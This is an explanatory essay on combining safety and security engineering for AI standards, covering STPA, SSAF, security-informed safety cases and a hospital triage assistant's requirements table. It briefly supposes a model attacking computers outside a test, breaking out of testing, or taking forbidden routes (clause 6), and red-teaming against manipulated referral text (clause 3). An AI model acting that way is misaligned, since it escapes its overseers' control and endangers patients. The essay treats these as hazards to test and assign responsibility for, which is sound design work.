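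The drawback is that teams working apart may notice conflicts late. Johnson and Kelly warn that by then, changing the design costs more.

### The case for one discipline

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in Bieder and Pettersen Gould's book that safety and security are "two sides of the same coin". She defines safety as freedom from accidents, and an accident as any undesired or unplanned event that causes a loss. The people with a stake in the system decide what counts as a loss, which could be a death, a polluted river or a failed space mission. Her definition does not limit what causes the loss, so it includes security. Engineers can therefore cover attackers by adding "a few extra causal scenarios" to their hazard analysis.

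Her example is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. The centrifuges had to stay below a maximum speed, and the dangerous action was a command to speed up once they had reached it. A controller might send that command because a sensor had failed or because an attacker had supplied a false reading. A mechanical speed limiter would prevent the damage in both cases.

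Analysts using Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), identify dangerous commands like this one and work out what could lead to them. The method suits AI because it doesn't assume that a component has to fail. A model can behave exactly as trained and still issue a dangerous command. It also avoids arguments about intent. An analyst could list "the model attacks a computer outside the test" as the dangerous action, with a wrong network setting, a reckless model and an outside hacker as possible causes.

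Engineers in SESAME, a European robotics project, have built software for this kind of merger. The project's *D4.3 Safety-Security Co-Engineering Framework* (2022) treats a security violation as a type of failure. Safety engineers already draw fault trees, which trace an accident back to combinations of failures, and security engineers draw attack trees, which break an attack into steps. SESAME gives both kinds of tree the same structure, so a broken motor and a forged command can appear in one diagram as causes of the same drone crash. It also estimates risk the same way for both.

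That shared estimate is a weak point. Johnson and Kelly argue that a single measure of risk throws away too much information about uncertainty.

Stuxnet is also a convenient example for Leveson because malware cannot rewrite a mechanical limiter, but many other remedies work against only one kind of cause. For example, a second sensor would protect against a fault in the first, but an attacker who controls the network could falsify both readings.

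Johnson and Kelly report that when other researchers tried a security version of STPA on a real car project, it worked best in the early concept phase and was not enough by itself. *Assuring Safety and Security* (Johnson, 2020) adds that this approach has trouble with security concerns that aren't directly about safety, such as privacy. Leveson's definition can count stolen medical records as a loss, but the team still needs someone who knows how attackers steal them.

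### How separate teams can work together

Johnson and Kelly's Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF) is a compromise. The safety team and the security team each keep their own methods and their own argument, and they meet at "synchronisation points" to exchange specified information. The technical part of the framework has five steps:

1. The teams agree on their goals, a shared vocabulary and when they will exchange information.
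2. Each team describes how it will gather evidence.
3. Each team sets out its own argument.
4. Together, they link related items, such as a software flaw on the security side and a hazard it could contribute to on the safety side.
5. When something changes, they follow the links to see what else they need to revise.

Johnson tries this on an insulin pump. The engineers assumed that their safety argument covered every way the pump could deliver insulin, commanded or not. Newly discovered security flaws then showed that the pump could cause harm in ways the argument didn't cover. With the links, the safety team can see which part of its argument to reopen.

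The security team's work can also create danger. For example, a firewall might block an unfamiliar message that is actually the command to stop a machine. Johnson calls this an interaction risk, and the teams are supposed to look for such risks when they meet. The safety team should also share its list of possible accidents with the security team, because the worst accident on it may be the one an attacker wants to cause.

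Johnson and colleagues tested the linking step on 27 software design requirements from IEC 61508 and 21 security requirements from Common Criteria, a standard for evaluating the security of products. They sorted the requirements into seven types and linked the ones that belonged together. For example, they grouped a safety requirement for a guaranteed maximum response time with a security requirement about which tasks get priority. If an attacker floods a controller with messages and urgent ones have to wait, the safety team can tell from the link that the guaranteed response time is in doubt.

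They then put the links into a Bayesian network, a model that calculates how a change in one thing affects the probability of others. An engineer enters which kind of security requirement the system has violated, and the network estimates the chance of a problem with timing, failure handling or communication. The safety team can respond without first becoming experts on Common Criteria. However, the estimate depends on the accuracy of the links, which came from expert judgement.

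The other part of SSAF concerns people and organisations. It covers whether the engineers are competent, how quickly they must pass on information and who has the authority to settle a conflict. An AI standard could turn these questions into requirements, such as a two-day limit for telling the safety team about a flaw in the update system.

SSAF is stricter here than IEC TR 63069, which lets safety engineers assume that an effective security environment exists. Under SSAF, the security team would have to support that assumption with evidence and tell the safety team if it stopped being true.

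### When an attack defeats a safety argument

Engineers can also start from an existing safety case and ask how an attacker could make each claim in it false. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) describes this approach. According to the paper, the hazards remain the same, but the likelihood that a hazard leads to an accident may change when someone is trying to cause one.

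The manufacturer of Zhao's self-driving car claims to have dealt with every hazard it identified. Suppose one safeguard brakes the car whenever the perception software is at least 30% confident that somebody is in the road. The forged update gets past the signature check, which is meant to prove that updates come from the manufacturer, and raises the threshold to 95%. The list of hazards is as complete as before and the brakes still work, but the car now drives on when the software is 80% confident that somebody is in the road.

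In a safety case, a "defeater" is a reason to doubt a claim. Zhao stresses that a forged update is a security threat that defeats a safety claim, but that this doesn't make security a kind of safety. Reviewers of safety cases therefore need security evidence too, including evidence that the manufacturer's suppliers protect the update process.

Going through the rest of the car's safety case in the way Bloomfield and colleagues suggest would raise further questions:

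- **Is the delivered car the same as the tested one?** Somebody in the supply chain could have tampered with it.
- **Will the car stay safe?** Attackers will improve during its lifetime, so the manufacturer may have to replace some equipment earlier than wear alone would require.
- **Can reviewers trust the evidence?** An attacker could alter a testing tool so that it deliberately leaves out faults.
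- **Which secrets affect safety?** A stolen signing key injures nobody by itself, but it could let a thief send forged updates to every car.

For AI systems, this review has to cover more than the model. Guidance from the University of York considers an autonomous vehicle in which only some components use machine learning. False data sent to the component that sets the target speed could make the vehicle hit an obstacle its laser sensors had already detected, or trigger the emergency brake in the middle of a junction. A standard that covered only the machine-learning model would not address either attack.

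### Does working together find more problems?

There is little evidence that joint work on safety and security finds more problems or saves money. Johnson's thesis only partly evaluated SSAF, using case studies, and concluded that it had "some utility". Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to show how well the framework handles the differences between the two fields without a full industrial trial. Conflicts found late plausibly cost more, but Johnson and Kelly don't estimate the savings from finding them earlier.

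Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) has run a trial that addressed safety and security together. According to its *Cyber Security Advisory* (2025), Dstl found no existing tool or practice for combining safety and human factors with the Ministry of Defence's approach to secure design. It hired a supplier to build one and try it on software for tracking drone deliveries to soldiers.

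In about a week, the supplier wrote 23 requirements for safety and human factors and eight for security, along with general user requirements. Dstl checked them all against topics it had chosen in advance. Coverage was 100% for organisation, 69% for equipment, 50% for training and zero for military doctrine. Dstl thought better time management, quality checks and more access to defence experts would have raised these figures. Some requirements also seem to have gone unnoticed because several people were adding material at once.

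The joint analysis did reach a useful conclusion outside its assignment, that the drone itself should detect forged GPS signals. But Dstl reports no comparison with separate safety and security teams doing the same job, so the trial can't show whether joint work found more. A fair test would give both kinds of team the same AI system with known flaws planted in it, then compare how many flaws they found and how long they took.

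Practical guidance has been published ahead of the evidence for it. Britain's railways have a code of practice on security-informed safety, available from NPSA, the government's protective security authority. In March 2025 the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a non-profit network of engineers, published *Security Informed Safety*, which uses SSAF to build a joint argument for safety and security. That summer, the page of SCSC's *Security Informed Safety Working Group* listed trade-offs between safety and security risks as unfinished work, and a project to map the two fields' terms was on hold.

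### Costs, budgets and models that act on their own

Keeping separate safety and security teams is expensive, and they also have to meet to coordinate their work. Johnson describes a trial of one method for weighing competing requirements that took two days and still didn't cover every scenario. A small AI company may have one person responsible for both safety and security. A standard could allow for this by requiring less work for low-risk systems, as long as that person still considered accidents and attacks separately.

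A merged team may be cheaper, but the better-funded side could set the team's priorities. Johnson and Kelly say that on safety-critical projects, the safety team is often large and well established, while the security team is small and short of skilled people, and its engineers may not have time to attend every meeting. Johnson and colleagues also find that many methods for combining safety and security are extended safety methods that discard much of the security information.

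The imbalance could go the other way in AI, especially if a national security agency runs the only compulsory tests. Coordination also doesn't give the weaker team more money. But if each team must produce its own argument, a thin argument is easier to notice than a missing paragraph in a joint report.

Dividing the work by intent creates another problem when an AI system acts harmfully on its own. The safety team may be looking for accidents and the security team for human attackers, so each could assume the other is handling a model that breaks out of a test. A standard can prevent this by listing the model's own behaviour as a possible source of harm and making someone responsible for it. Johnson and colleagues expect projects to need a new role, similar to a systems integrator, for goals that neither team covers.

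Coordinating safety and security seems the best default for AI standards, although nobody has shown that it works better than merging them. Both teams can use one list of losses, as Leveson suggests, but the system still needs both average-case and worst-case tests.

### Rewriting "the system shall be safe and secure"

Bloomfield and colleagues take a similar sentence, "System is safe and secure", and split it into issues that concern only safety, only security, or both. They also suggest matching claims and evidence to the organisations responsible for them. Help Net Security's *Be a good AI ancestor* (2026), an opinion piece, likewise argues that AI safety should copy cybersecurity by setting limits, testing them and proving compliance.

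Suppose a hospital wants an AI triage assistant for its emergency department. The assistant reads a nurse's notes and any referral letter for each arriving patient, then suggests how urgently the patient needs a doctor. The nurse makes the final decision. The hospital could replace the requirement "the system shall be safe and secure" with seven clauses. The numbers in these clauses are examples, and a real hospital would have to choose its own.

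| The assistant must | Harm or asset | Assumed user or attacker | Evidence | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recognise emergencies | Injury from late treatment | A trained nurse who enters accurate notes | It misses at most 12 of 2,000 past emergencies that the supplier has never seen | Hospital's clinical safety officer |
| 2. Let nurses catch its mistakes | Injury from late treatment | A tired nurse at the end of a shift | Nurses correct at least 90% of planted mistakes in a simulated shift | Head of emergency nursing |
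| 3. Resist manipulated text | Injury from late treatment | An outsider who can send a referral letter but cannot log in | Specialists spend 200 hours trying and never get an emergency rated as less urgent | Hospital's security officer |
| 4. Reject forged updates | The model and its settings | An attacker who controls the download server but lacks the signing key | It rejects every forged update in a test, and an outside auditor checks how the supplier protects the key | Supplier's head of product security |
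| 5. Keep records private | Patients' records | A thief with one nurse's password | In a test break-in, the password opens only the records of patients now in the department | Hospital's data protection officer |
| 6. Stay within its permissions | Records and other computers | No attacker, but the assistant itself may try a forbidden route | It makes no unauthorised change in 1,000 test runs, including tasks it cannot complete | Supplier's head of AI testing |
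| 7. Fail without stopping care | Injury from delay | Any cause, from a power cut to ransomware | Staff switch to paper within five minutes in a drill every three months | Emergency department manager |

Clauses 1 and 2 are about safety, clause 5 is about security, and clauses 3, 4 and 7 are about both. Clause 6 is hard to classify by intent, but the hospital can test it without classifying it.

Clause 1 allows 12 misses in 2,000, or 0.6%. That result would give the hospital about 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, if future patients resemble past ones. Clause 3 specifies how hard the testers must try instead of a failure rate, because they are looking for a single input that works.

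The people responsible would still have to talk to each other. To protect records under clause 5, the data protection officer might want the assistant to log nurses out after two idle minutes, which could delay a nurse who has just been resuscitating somebody. A genuine update that passes clause 4 could make the assistant worse at recognising emergencies, so the clinical safety officer would have to repeat the clause 1 test before the hospital used the update. And if the specialists succeed under clause 3, the clinical safety officer needs to know the same day, because the clause 1 result holds only if nobody has manipulated the text.
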